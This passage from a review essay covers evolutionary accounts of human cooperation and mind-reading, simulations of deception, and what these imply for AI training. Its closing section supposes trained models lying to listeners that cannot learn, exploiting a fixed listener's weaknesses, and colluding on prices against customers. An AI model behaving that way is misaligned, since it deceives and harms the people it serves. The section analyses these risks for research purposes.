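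Experiments have compared how chimpanzees and young children share. When two chimpanzees had to pull a rope together to bring a board of food within reach, they often succeeded if the food lay in two piles. If it lay in one pile, the dominant animal tended to take everything, and its partner gradually stopped helping. Pairs of three-year-old children kept cooperating in both cases.

Katharina Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello then tested whether children share more equally after working together. Their apparatus gave one child three toys and the other one. According to the Max Planck Society's *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), three-year-olds shared equally when they had earned the toys together, but kept most of them when they had done no work or had worked separately side by side. In one comparison of 24 cases, the split was equal 75% of the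 time after joint work and 25% after parallel work. Chimpanzees rarely let a partner take food, and how they had obtained it made no difference.

This result fits the interdependence argument most closely, because a general fondness for sharing would have led the children to share after a windfall as well. But adults have been telling three-year-olds to share for years, so the experiment cannot separate an evolved tendency from a learned one.

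### Help with raising children

Infants start to share attention at about nine months, many years before they can hunt, which is too early if the skill evolved for foraging. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy instead attributes it to cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the mother help raise the young. Ape mothers raise their young almost alone, while in human societies fathers, grandparents and others provide on average about half of the care after early infancy. A human baby has to win over several adults, some less familiar than its mother, and compete with siblings for their attention. In Hrdy's account, babies who could judge an adult's mood and hold an adult's interest survived more often. From about two months, human babies take turns exchanging smiles and sounds with adults, which infant apes do not do with their mothers.

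An advantage of the cooperative breeding theory is that it can be tested on other species that breed cooperatively. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik reviewed observations and experiments on many of these species and concluded that cooperative breeding makes animals more willing to help others. But it does not necessarily make them more intelligent. Dunbar and Shultz note that marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys that rear their young cooperatively, have smaller brains than one would expect for primates.

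*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (Hawkes, 2023) explains how shared care could have begun. As Africa grew drier, plants that store starch underground spread. Adults can reliably dig up these tubers, but small children are too weak to. Among the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania, Hawkes and colleagues found that a mother's foraging usually fed her children, but when she had a newborn, they depended on their grandmother's food. With that help, mothers could have the next baby sooner, and women who aged slowly had more surviving grandchildren. In a computer simulation by Peter Kim, this process turned a population with chimpanzee lifespans into one in which about a third of adult women were past childbearing, as among human hunter-gatherers.

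Hawkes objects that Tomasello assumes what he should explain, because the advantages cooperation brings to people with a culture cannot explain why their ancestors first became more cooperative. Hawkes also doubts that hunting fed early families, since Hadza men seldom bring down large game and plants make up most of the diet.

Tomasello has accepted part of this argument. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) call his earlier reply, that children need time to practise adult skills, inadequate, and they combine the two theories. They propose that babies' skills at engaging adults lasted into later life, where they proved useful for foraging, while skills that helped adult foragers began to develop earlier in childhood. The account of infancy fills the gap left by his earlier reply, and the foraging account is still needed because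 attracting a grandmother's attention does not require anything as complex as a language or a system of norms. The combined theory is harder to refute, because almost any age at which a cooperative skill appears will fit one account or the other.

### Friendliness and the farm foxes

Brian Hare, another of the researchers behind the food-competition experiments, emphasizes temperament in explaining human cooperation. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans became better at cooperating because selection acted against aggression, much as it did when people domesticated dogs. Human groups could have caused this selection without deliberate breeding, by avoiding, expelling or killing their most violent members. Individuals who were less fearful and aggressive could then use their existing social skills to work with others.

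The main experimental support comes from foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, selecting them only for how calmly they reacted to people. In 2005 Hare and colleagues tested kits from this line by hiding food and then pointing to the right container. The kits used the gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness. The breeders had not selected for reading gestures, so the skill seems to have come with the change in temperament.

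In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came not from the wild but from stock that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the nineteenth century, and that some of those animals were already tame or had spotted coats. They therefore questioned the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selecting for tameness brings a set of physical changes, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Their criticism does little to weaken the gesture result, because both lines in that comparison came from farm stock. It weakens the argument about humans more, because that argument relies partly on shorter faces and smaller brow ridges in later skulls as signs of domestication.

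It is also uncertain what the foxes gained, since a calmer kit may understand pointing no better than a nervous one and may simply be less distracted by the person pointing. This is compatible with Hare's theory, in which temperament affects whether animals use the social skills they already have. But the theory then explains only why humans use their social abilities so readily together, and another theory is needed to explain the origin of joint goals. Tomasello gives tolerance a similar role, as an early condition that made sharing a carcass possible.

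Bonobos offer a second test, because Hare thinks they also domesticated themselves. In 2007, Hare and colleagues found that bonobos were more tolerant around food than chimpanzees and cooperated better when one animal could have taken all the food. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, published in 2023, reports that bonobos also cooperated better in new groups. But the two species scored about equally on tolerance in that study, so something else, perhaps closer attention to a partner's face and eyes, may explain the difference.

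### Disputes over the gap between apes and humans

Tomasello, Hrdy and Hare all assume that humans cooperate in ways that apes do not, but Tomasello draws the sharpest distinction between humans and apes. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz object to his Vygotskian hypothesis. They argue that monkeys and apes cooperate too, that a theory about a single species is special pleading, and that this one does not explain why brain size rises with group size across primates.

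The last objection is the weakest, because the hypothesis is meant to explain only what sets humans apart. On the first objection, the two sides mean different things by cooperation. Baboons that travel together for safety have to adjust to one another, but they need no joint goal in Bratman's sense. Dunbar and Shultz are still right that this adjustment is demanding, so it is doubtful that rivalry alone prepared apes for the step to human social cognition. The charge of special pleading has some merit, because a theory about one species cannot be checked by comparing many species, as Burkart and van Schaik did for cooperative breeding. Dunbar and Shultz themselves allow that Vygotskian intelligence may be how humans came to manage much larger societies.

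Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, dispute the evidence for a sharp divide between humans and other apes. Apes raised among people follow pointing better than other apes do, and others can learn to follow it after about a dozen exposures. Apes also sometimes point, including in the wild, although Moll and Tomasello wrote in 2007 that nobody had reliably documented one ape pointing for another. Humans vary too, and people in some cultures seldom point with the hand. One study compared how human and chimpanzee infants share attention to objects, in three settings for each species. It found no feature unique to the humans, and the two species' ranges overlapped.

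Many of the children in the classic experiments came from Western cities, so some of what looked like a difference between species may be a difference in upbringing. Sauciuc and Persson describe their review as selective, though, and do not claim that apes cooperate as well as humans. Their evidence supports a gradual origin, in which apes have the beginnings of shared attention and humans developed it much further.

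Apes also use their social skills to cooperate. In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017) found that apes made their choices more visible to a cooperator than to a competitor, and did particularly well when cooperating.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, then tested communication. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups while a second experimenter, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked his view. The barrier was then removed, and for ten seconds the partner looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it. The partner behaved the same way in both conditions, so the bonobo could only go by whether he had been able to see the food being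 hidden.

Three male bonobos each completed 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen the food being hidden. The odds of pointing for a knowledgeable partner were about 0.3 times the odds for an ignorant one. One bonobo, Nyota, also took part in a control test and pointed less when nobody was there, which suggests that he was communicating and not just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

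Tauzin (2025) offers a simpler explanation in a published reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*. Practice trials had taught the bonobos that a partner who saw where the food was hidden would hand it over without pointing from them. If he had not seen and they did nothing, they could expect food only a third of the time, when he guessed correctly. They might therefore have learnt when pointing gets them food without representing what the partner knew. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning over the test trials, but that does not rule out habits formed in the practice trials or over years of life with people. In Tauzin's earlier experiments, which gave no such practice, apes and infants both adapted their pointing, but only infants did so in a way that gave an ignorant partner more information. A more demanding test would be whether bonobos are surprised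 when an ignorant person goes straight to the right one of 50 hiding places.

Even on the richer reading, the bonobos were pointing to get food for themselves. Moll and Tomasello had already accepted that apes familiar with people will point to make them fetch things, and had argued that humans differ in wanting to inform others. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what apes can do than of what they are inclined to do. Wild chimpanzees may come closer to informing others for the others' benefit. Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that chimpanzees who find a snake give more warning calls if nearby companions have not seen it. The callers gain no food by this, although outside a controlled experiment it is hard to rule out that they were reacting to how their companions behaved.

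## Whether competition or cooperation selects for reading minds

The two accounts first disagree about which kind of social life makes mind-reading useful enough to evolve. On the narrow Machiavellian view, it should be most useful among rivals, while Tomasello's theory implies that its distinctively human forms are most useful among partners. Researchers have explored this question with simulations in which players meet, score points and breed over thousands of generations. These models can show what their rules would favour, but not what happened to our ancestors. Most of them favour social intelligence when players gain from working together but could also gain by cheating, which fits neither account exactly. However, the deepest mind-reading evolved in a model where players only competed.

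### Neural networks that evolve by playing games

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of small neural networks, programs in which simple units called nodes pass numbers to one another. Pairs of networks played repeated games in which each player either cooperated or defected every round. Each network took in both players' payoffs from one round and output its probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for calculation and ten for memory. A network without any of these extra nodes made the same move every time.

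The simulation ran as follows.

1. The computer created 50 random networks.
2. Every network played a repeated game against every other.
3. Each network's fitness was its average payoff per round, minus a cost that rose with its number of nodes.
4. Fitter networks were more likely to reproduce. Their offspring could mutate, which changed the strength of their connections or added or removed nodes.
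5. The parents died, and the offspring played in their turn, for 50,000 generations.

McNally and colleagues ran this ten times for each of two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the digging, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. If players met only once, cooperation would die out in the prisoner's dilemma and settle at about 23% in the snowdrift game.

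In each generation, McNally and colleagues measured whether networks with more nodes had higher fitness. Larger networks had the greatest advantage when populations moved from those two baselines towards more cooperation. A network needs no memory to defect like everyone else, but once some opponents cooperate, a network does better if it can tell them from the ones that don't.

Larger networks did not make populations more cooperative overall. They were associated with less cooperation on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of −0.23) and very slightly more in the snowdrift game (0.009). In both games, cooperation varied more widely with larger networks because populations went through cycles.

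### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs that McNally and colleagues used show how such a cycle works. Two cooperators get 6 each per round and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. Tit-for-tat is a simple conditional strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, the player named on the left earns:

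| | against tit-for-tat | against a defector | against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 19 | 60 |
| Defector | 25 | 20 | 70 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point by trusting a defector in the first round, but when it meets its own kind it earns 35 more than a defector would. Suppose a share *p* of opponents play tit-for-tat and the rest defect. Tit-for-tat does better than defecting if

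60*p* + 19(1 − *p*) > 25*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/36

So conditional play is advantageous once more than 1 in 36 opponents use it. In a population of 50 where everyone plays everyone else, three tit-for-tat players are enough.

But tit-for-tat needs nodes to react to an opponent, and constant defection needs none. If those nodes carry a penalty of *k* points over the ten rounds, the condition becomes *p* > (1 + *k*)/36. With a penalty of 5, more than one opponent in six must already play tit-for-tat for it to outscore constant defection, and with a penalty of 17, more than half must. With a penalty of 35 or more, it never does. Intelligence that carries a penalty therefore has trouble getting started among defectors, even when everyone would be better off if it spread.

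Tit-for-tat also has trouble lasting. Once everyone plays it, nobody defects, and the ability to respond to defection has no use. If that ability lowers the payoff by 5 per match, tit-for-tat earns 55, while an unconditional cooperator earns 60 and spreads. When unconditional cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population, a stray defector earns more than tit-for-tat does. Above seven-ninths, the defector also earns more than the unconditional cooperators. Defectors then take over, and the cycle can start again.

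The evolved networks were more varied than this. Some forgave a first defection, and some stopped cooperating with opponents that seemed never to cooperate. Others cooperated at first to win trust, then defected. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as conditional strategies became more common, the kind of arms race Humphrey described. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies resembling tit-for-tat had this effect only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was less common, harsher conditional strategies strengthened selection for larger networks.

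These results concern social intelligence in a broad sense. The networks' only inputs were payoffs, and none had to infer what another player believed. McNally and colleagues counted nodes much as biologists measure brains, so they measured how complex a network's behaviour could be, but not how it used that capacity.

### How deceivers live off cooperators

A false cooperator benefits only where others are willing to cooperate. McNally and Jackson modelled a population of cooperators, hidden deceivers and honest defectors to work out where it settles if cooperators learn to spot deceit. They assumed that deception nearly always works when deceivers are rare and almost never works when they are the norm. A lone deceiver therefore always does better than the cooperators around it, as long as hiding reduces its fitness less than helping would.

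With the same payoffs and error rate as in the earlier example, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both earn 0.35 per encounter, compared with 1.0 when everyone cooperates. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so cooperators' vigilance still keeps honest defectors out. If deceivers became much more common, they would waste effort disguising themselves from one another, and honest defectors would replace them.

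McNally and Jackson suggest that conditional cooperation selected in humans for both the abilities needed to deceive and those needed to share intentions. But their model does not specify how a deceiver hides its defection, so it cannot show that deceivers need to read minds.

*Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate* (2023) models animals that keep track of a partner through their feelings towards it instead of judging its intentions each time. This helps cooperation get started when intentions are hard to read, but makes the animals easy to fool. Their cooperation generally lasted only if deceit was impossible or extremely disadvantageous to the deceiver. Courtship, a trial period before a pair forms a bond, sometimes protected them, but only when deceit put the deceiver at a disadvantage.

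### How many steps ahead it pays to think

Other researchers have built players that do represent one another's minds, and have varied how many steps the players reason. A zero-order player tracks only what its opponent tends to do. A first-order player considers what the opponent expects or wants, and a second-order player considers what the opponent thinks the player expects. Suppose Ann has just played paper in rock-paper-scissors. A zero-order Bob expects paper again and plays scissors. A first-order Ann foresees this and plays rock. A second-order Bob foresees her rock and plays paper.

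De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested the Machiavellian hypothesis with three versions of rock-paper-scissors and a bidding game, all zero-sum. First-order players clearly beat zero-order players, and second-order players generally beat first-order ones. Third-order reasoning helped only slightly, and fourth-order reasoning hardly ever helped. One reason is that a second-order player who cannot predict a third-order opponent keeps changing strategy, which makes the second-order player hard to predict too. Simple games may not require mind-reading. In rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling the opponent's beliefs, and a player who chooses at random cannot lose on average.

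*Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) compared a competitive game with a more cooperative one. In hide-and-seek, the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. In the "battle of the sexes", two players do best by choosing the same option, though each prefers a different one. Five kinds of player, from zero-order to fourth-order, played each other in every combination, and the more points a kind scored, the more common it became.

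In hide-and-seek, zero-order players died out first, then each higher order in turn, until only fourth-order players were left. In the cooperative game, zero-order players also died out, but the population settled into a mixture of first-order and second-order players. A deeper player can use its better predictions to beat a shallower opponent in a contest, but when the two want to coordinate, the shallower player benefits because its partner can predict it and adapt. First-order players scored highest of all when paired with deeper partners, but two first-order players did badly together because neither correctly predicted the other.

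When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, deep mind-readers still won out if most encounters were competitive. Above a certain share of cooperative encounters, first-order and second-order players made up most of the population. The longer each pair played, the smaller that share needed to be.

De Weerd and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning generally helps less in cooperative games. *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* studies a game in which one player knows the goal and can tell the other only by moving a token around a board. Mind-reading makes this kind of cooperation more efficient, but partners have less need than rivals to reason deeply about each other, because partners try to be predictable while rivals try not to be.

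### Bargaining over coloured chips

Negotiation combines competitive and cooperative motives. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) uses a game called Colored Trails, in which players spend coloured chips to cross a board towards a goal. Two rival traders each offer to swap chips with a third player, who accepts the better offer or refuses both. To make a deal, a trader has to make an offer that helps the third player and beats the rival's.

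When the board, chips and goals were the same in every simulated game, a zero-order trader gained about 15 points from a negotiation against a zero-order rival, and a first-order trader gained 16.8. When all three changed each game, the zero-order trader gained nothing and the first-order trader gained 22. The zero-order trader had learnt which offers succeeded on a familiar board, which didn't help it on a new one. It ended up asking for all the chips and offering none.

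The traders' mind-reading often benefited the customer more than the traders themselves. On the unchanging board, two second-order traders gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than the 15.0 that two zero-order traders gained, but their customer gained 28.1 points instead of 21.4. The second-order traders made better offers only when they expected their rival to make a good one too, not out of kindness. Third-order reasoning benefited only the trader who used it.

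In an earlier version, *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), two players bargained without full information about each other. First-order reasoning helped little, but second-order reasoning helped a lot, because it let players work out how to communicate what they wanted. Human volunteers also used second-order reasoning unprompted when they bargained with a program capable of it.

### Whether mixed motives matter most

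One could reasonably conclude from results like these that mixed motives reward social intelligence more than pure rivalry or pure harmony does. If everyone always defects, or everyone always cooperates, a fixed rule is enough. Between these extremes, a player has to decide whom to help and when, and has to watch for pretence. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship can hold intelligence back for this reason, since relatives may evolve to help one another unconditionally. Ants, for example, cooperate closely with very limited brains.

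The simulations support this conclusion less directly than they seem to. Both of McNally and colleagues' games have mixed motives. Selection for larger networks peaks as cooperation spreads in these games, but the study includes no zero-sum or common-interest game for comparison. The "cooperative" game in Devaine and colleagues' study also has mixed motives, because each player prefers a different outcome, and it favoured shallower mind-reading than pure rivalry did. The conclusion therefore holds better for conditional cooperation and detecting cheats than for reasoning many steps ahead.

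De Weerd and colleagues' results suggest instead that mind-reading helps when other individuals are hard to predict from experience. In their trading game, the advantage of first-order reasoning rose from about 2 points to 22 when the setting became unpredictable, even though the motives stayed the same. Rivals can be unpredictable on purpose, and partners can be hard to predict because circumstances keep changing. If this explanation is right, mixed motives matter partly because they add uncertainty about whether a partner will stay loyal.

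The claim that cooperation creates openings for deceit is better supported. When help is conditional, a cheat gains by passing for someone who deserves it. False cooperators also evolved in McNally and colleagues' networks without anyone designing them. The comparison across primate species supports the claim too, though it relies on anecdotes.

Mind-reading does not by itself make players cooperate. Devaine and colleagues note that their players choose the selfish move in the prisoner's dilemma however deeply they reason. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that infers what others are like and cooperates with those that seem to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in their evolutionary simulations. Theory of mind lets this player find suitable partners, but the researchers built in its willingness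 to cooperate with them.

### When shared intentions spread

None of these players can form a joint goal, the ability that matters most in Tomasello's account. *Emergence of Shared Intentionality Is Coupled to the Advance of Cumulative Culture* (Angus and Newton, 2015) models the simplest form of this ability, in which two neighbours can jointly change their actions. In the model, 64 groups of 32 individuals play a game with no scope for cheating. Two neighbours who both use an old tool get 1 each, two who both use a new tool get more, and two who use different tools get nothing. Groups that adopt new tools faster can replace slower ones.

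Even in such a harmonious setting, the ability to plan together spread easily only when new tools were much better than old ones. Suppose two friends each have one other neighbour, who uses the old tool.

- If the new tool is worth 1.2 and both friends use it, each earns 1.2. Neither would give it up alone, which would earn 1. If they can agree to go back together, each earns 2, so they drop the new tool.
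- If the new tool is worth 2.2 and both friends still use the old one, each earns 2. Neither would switch alone, which would earn nothing. If they can switch together, each earns 2.2, so they take it up.

At 1.2, groups with many joint planners were slow to adopt new tools, and groups without them took over. At 2.2, the joint planners' groups moved ahead. Selection against joint planning disappeared when Angus and Newton weakened the competition between groups, while selection in its favour was robust. The results fit Tomasello's idea that joint goals evolved when working together suddenly became far more valuable. They also show that common interests alone are not enough for joint planning to evolve. But the simulated pairs only coordinate a switch between tools, and the model does not represent the mutual awareness that Tomasello considers essential.

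### Food, partners and the size of the human brain

All these simulations leave out how much energy a growing person can spend on the brain, the body and reproduction. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled this and looked for the mix of challenges that would produce brains and bodies of modern human size. The best match consisted mostly of ecological challenges, such as getting food from the environment. Cooperation made up a smaller share, and competition between groups the smallest. Competition between individuals, which drives Humphrey's ratchet, seemed unimportant.

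A later model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and related species. In the model, brains expanded without direct selection for brain size, because brain size was genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. This correlation arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and, apparently, could build on accumulated culture. If this is right, asking what large brains were selected for may be the wrong question.

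González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, propose judging rival models by how well each predicts brain and body sizes, both over evolution and as individuals grow. That is a demanding standard for theories that have mostly relied on verbal argument. But brain size is a crude measure of mind-reading ability, because brains can grow for many reasons and a social skill may depend on one small part of the brain.

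Comparisons of whole-brain size across living primates could miss a social effect that is confined to particular regions. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, again linked brain size to diet and other ecological factors, with some evidence for social life as well. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) reports that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard food is to find, predicted whole-brain size much better than population density, a rough measure of social demands. For the frontal pole, a region at the very front of the brain that helps control behaviour, the two mattered about equally.

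### Strategists and imitators in a sticker game

In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tested what children use mind-reading for. They compared the narrow Machiavellian hypothesis with a third account, the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew because they helped their owners learn useful knowledge from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) developed this account as a formal model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In the version that Baimel and colleagues tested, mind-reading evolved mainly to improve this learning, for example by helping a learner tell what a teacher means to do from what the teacher does by accident.

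The experiment involved 280 children in Vancouver, aged about three to seven. Each child watched two adults play three rounds of a game. One adult, the proposer, divided four stickers between two baskets, and the other, the responder, chose which basket to keep. The child then took the proposer's place for four rounds against the same responder. Some children had seen the proposer make an even split. Others had seen a split of three and one, after which a "selfish" responder took the three or a "nice" one took the single sticker. A control group could not see how the adults divided the stickers.

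A strategist would split evenly with the selfish responder, earning two stickers a round instead of one, and unevenly with the nice one, earning three. An imitator would copy the adult every time. The children mostly imitated. In the first round, 91% of those who had seen an even split chose one themselves, compared with 62% of the control group and 28% of those who had seen an uneven split. That last share was the same whether the responder had been nice or selfish. Copying an uneven split with the selfish responder earned four stickers over the game, while even splits would have earned eight, yet the children changed their choices only slightly from round to round.

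Children who scored higher on mind-reading tests were no better at winning stickers, but they copied the adult proposer more selectively, imitating fewer pointless actions such as tapping and shuffling the stickers. Children with higher general cognitive ability imitated more of these actions.

Baimel and colleagues take this as evidence for the cultural hypothesis over the Machiavellian one, but the experiment may have favoured imitation. The adults presented their rounds as a demonstration of how to play, and a young child in an unfamiliar game has good reason to copy them. The best strategy also required little mind-reading, because a child only had to notice which basket the responder always took. And the results are weak evidence about adults, since the cultural hypothesis itself predicts that people learn the local rules first and exploit them later.

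The experiment also does not test shared intentionality directly, because the child and the responder had no joint goal and any sticker one won was lost to the other. It does show that children who can read minds do not automatically use the skill to outwit an opponent, even when they could gain by it.

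## What each account predicts for AI training and how far the analogy holds

Humphrey, Byrne and Tomasello set out to explain animals and people, so applying their accounts to AI requires substitutions, most obviously reward for offspring. The narrow Machiavellian account then predicts that a model should become good at reading others when it earns reward by outwitting them. If its reward depends on partners, it should learn to form joint goals, according to the cooperative account. Some AI researchers have drawn on the same literature and published expectations about contests and teamwork.

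### Competitive games

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a solitary version of Go, a board game about surrounding territory with stones, to explain why rivals make a learner cleverer. A lone player does best by placing stones along the edge of the board, and has nothing left to learn after discovering this. Once a second player joins, every good strategy gives the opponent a reason to find a counter-strategy. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum, and cite Humphrey's theory as an example from human evolution.

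Self-play produces this effect in AI. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win, so it would have no reward to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because the beginner plays a copy of itself, which is always about as good as it is.

Progress can also stall when players cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep adapting to each other go from rock to paper to scissors and back again. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe a similar tendency in two-player zero-sum games generally, where skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle. Developers can delay this by adding opponents from earlier in training or deliberately different ones. Skill should therefore rise and then level off, and it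 should level off later if opponents vary. A higher win rate would not confirm that a model understands other players better, because remembering an opponent's past moves can be enough to win a simple game. Researchers would also have to test whether the model has become better at predicting what other players know and want.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain why lying in words has little use in pure conflict. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, each does better to ignore whatever the other wants it to hear. Misleading acts can still work, as when a poker player bets heavily on a weak hand, because the opponent has to respond to the bet. Lying in words works when the players' interests partly overlap, because the listener then has a reason to listen. One-against-one contests should therefore teach bluffing and concealment, and mixed-motive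 games, where interests partly overlap, should also teach lying.

The two accounts disagree about how well a model trained through competition would work with a partner. Moll and Tomasello's theory implies that competition teaches skills that other apes have, such as tracking what a rival has seen, but not how to form joint goals. Dafoe and colleagues likewise write that two-player zero-sum games give machines no opportunity to learn to cooperate. The narrow Machiavellian account gives more reason to expect cooperative skill, because Byrne thinks selection favoured a general ability to learn social tricks, which should be useful with partners as well as rivals.

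### Persuasion rewards

Both accounts predict that rewarding a model for persuasion will make it better at judging what listeners believe, and will make it lie when lies change beliefs more than the truth does. The evolutionary literature also suggests that the listener matters, since primates learn to ignore habitual liars. In training, however, the listener may be a fixed program that starts afresh in every conversation and cannot learn from being fooled.

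Suppose an honest message raises a listener's belief by 0.2 and a lie raises it by 0.5, but a listener who catches a lie ignores the speaker from then on. Over ten conversations on different subjects, an honest speaker raises belief by a total of 2.0. A liar caught after the first conversation raises it by only 0.5, but a liar who has a new listener each time raises it by 5.0.

Models should therefore lie less if they train with listeners that remember and learn. A model that trains with one fixed listener should also learn to exploit that listener's particular weaknesses, and be less persuasive with others. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at non-binding talk that carries no direct penalty for the speaker may help cooperation more than it helps coercion, because people can ignore a speaker who is not worth hearing. A fixed training listener can't learn to ignore such a speaker.

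On the cooperative account, rewarding a model for persuasion should also not make it better at noticing what a listener needs to know, because the reward does not reinforce the urge to inform others, which Tomasello considers distinctively human.

### Cooperative objectives

Tomasello's theory implies that a joint reward should favour sharing information, noticing what a partner cannot see and switching roles. The narrow Machiavellian account predicts less improvement, because there is nobody to outwit. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that closely united groups may favour simpler members, since clever ones are useful but hard to control. In social mammals, groups of closer relatives show less aggression and coalition-building, and their members have smaller brains. An AI team rewarded only for its joint result might similarly settle into fixed roles that require little understanding of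 others.

What a model learns from cooperative training may depend on its partners. In Tomasello's account, early foragers could refuse a bad partner and had to work with several others. A model that trains with a copy of itself has only one partner, which shares its habits. Two copies learning to carry a table together might always turn left at a doorway without watching each other. Either one would then collide with a partner who turns right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that artificial teams tend to cope poorly with new situations. Dafoe and colleagues describe self-driving cars that did well among other self-driving cars but struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at intersections. The cooperative account therefore predicts that a model will cooperate well with strangers only if it has trained with varied partners.

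When teammates share all their payoffs, a lie that harms the team also harms the liar, so such lies should become rare. Sharing payoffs doesn't protect outsiders, though, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that AI systems that set prices may collude against customers. They also doubt that developers can easily teach cooperative skill without teaching coercive skill. Understanding someone's weaknesses is useful for threatening them as well as helping them, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

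### The predictions side by side

AI researchers have published the predictions marked "published" for artificial agents. The rest are inferences from the two evolutionary accounts.

| Training and trait | Narrow Machiavellian account | Cooperative account | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests: skill | Rises with the opponents' skill, then levels off (published) | Rises for reading rivals, but not for forming joint goals | Machiavellian: the model predicts others no better than one trained on puzzles. Cooperative: it forms joint goals as well as one trained with partners. |
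| Contests: deception | More bluffing; more lying where interests partly overlap (published) | The same, towards rivals | Both: no increase, even where deception pays |
| Contests: new partners | Skill carries over | Poor cooperation (published) | Machiavellian: skill disappears with unfamiliar players. Cooperative: the model cooperates as well as one trained with partners. |
| Persuasion: skill | Better at judging what listeners believe | The same, but no better at judging what they need to know | Both: the model persuades more but predicts beliefs no better. Cooperative: it also becomes better at informing. |
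| Persuasion: deception | Common if listeners cannot learn, rarer if they can | Common if speaker and listener share no goal | Machiavellian: a listener that learns makes no difference. Cooperative: a shared goal makes no difference. |
| Persuasion: new listeners | Weak after a fixed listener, stronger after one that learns | No more helpful in joint tasks | Machiavellian: the training listener makes no difference. Cooperative: helpfulness rises. |
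| Teamwork: skill | Little gain, and members may become simpler (published) | Better at sharing information and switching roles | Machiavellian: large gains although nobody can cheat. Cooperative: teams succeed through fixed routines. |
| Teamwork: deception | Rare within the team, but not towards outsiders | Rare within the team, with more volunteering of information | Both: teammates mislead one another at the team's expense |
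| Teamwork: new partners | Poor (published), especially with partners who may cheat | Good after training with varied partners | Machiavellian: the model handles cheats as well as one trained in contests. Cooperative: varied partners make no difference. |

Teamwork is the clearest test, because the Machiavellian account predicts that it adds little skill, while the cooperative account predicts gains in the most distinctively human skills. Persuasion is a weaker test because the two accounts make mostly the same predictions about it.

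### Three views of the analogy

All these predictions assume that we can learn something about training from evolution. The strongest version of this assumption is that, in both animals and models, the pressure that produces a social skill also produces a motive to use it in a certain way. Tomasello and colleagues argue that selection for collaboration favoured both the skill and the wish to share goals, but applying this claim to AI is a further step. *The SocialAI school* uses Tomasello's work to choose which skills artificial agents should learn, such as joint attention, rather than to predict the agents' motives.

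Tomasello thinks AI could benefit from the study of evolution. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he argues that the species leading to humans had a series of increasingly complex architectures, or ways of organising an agent's decisions, and that humans then formed shared agencies through language. His claim is about how agents are built and doesn't address which rewards produce which motives. It may count against the strongest view, because a cooperative reward might fail to produce shared intentionality in a model with the wrong architecture.

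On a more modest view, only the structure of incentives carries over. Leibo and colleagues call an evolving species, a learning program and a changing society "adaptive units", and argue that many of the same principles apply to all three. Kuipers (2022) argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that any decision-maker, whether a person, a company or an AI, will exploit trusting partners if its goals leave out trust. These arguments imply that a model will deceive or cooperate depending on which its incentives favor, whether or not it has a lasting character.

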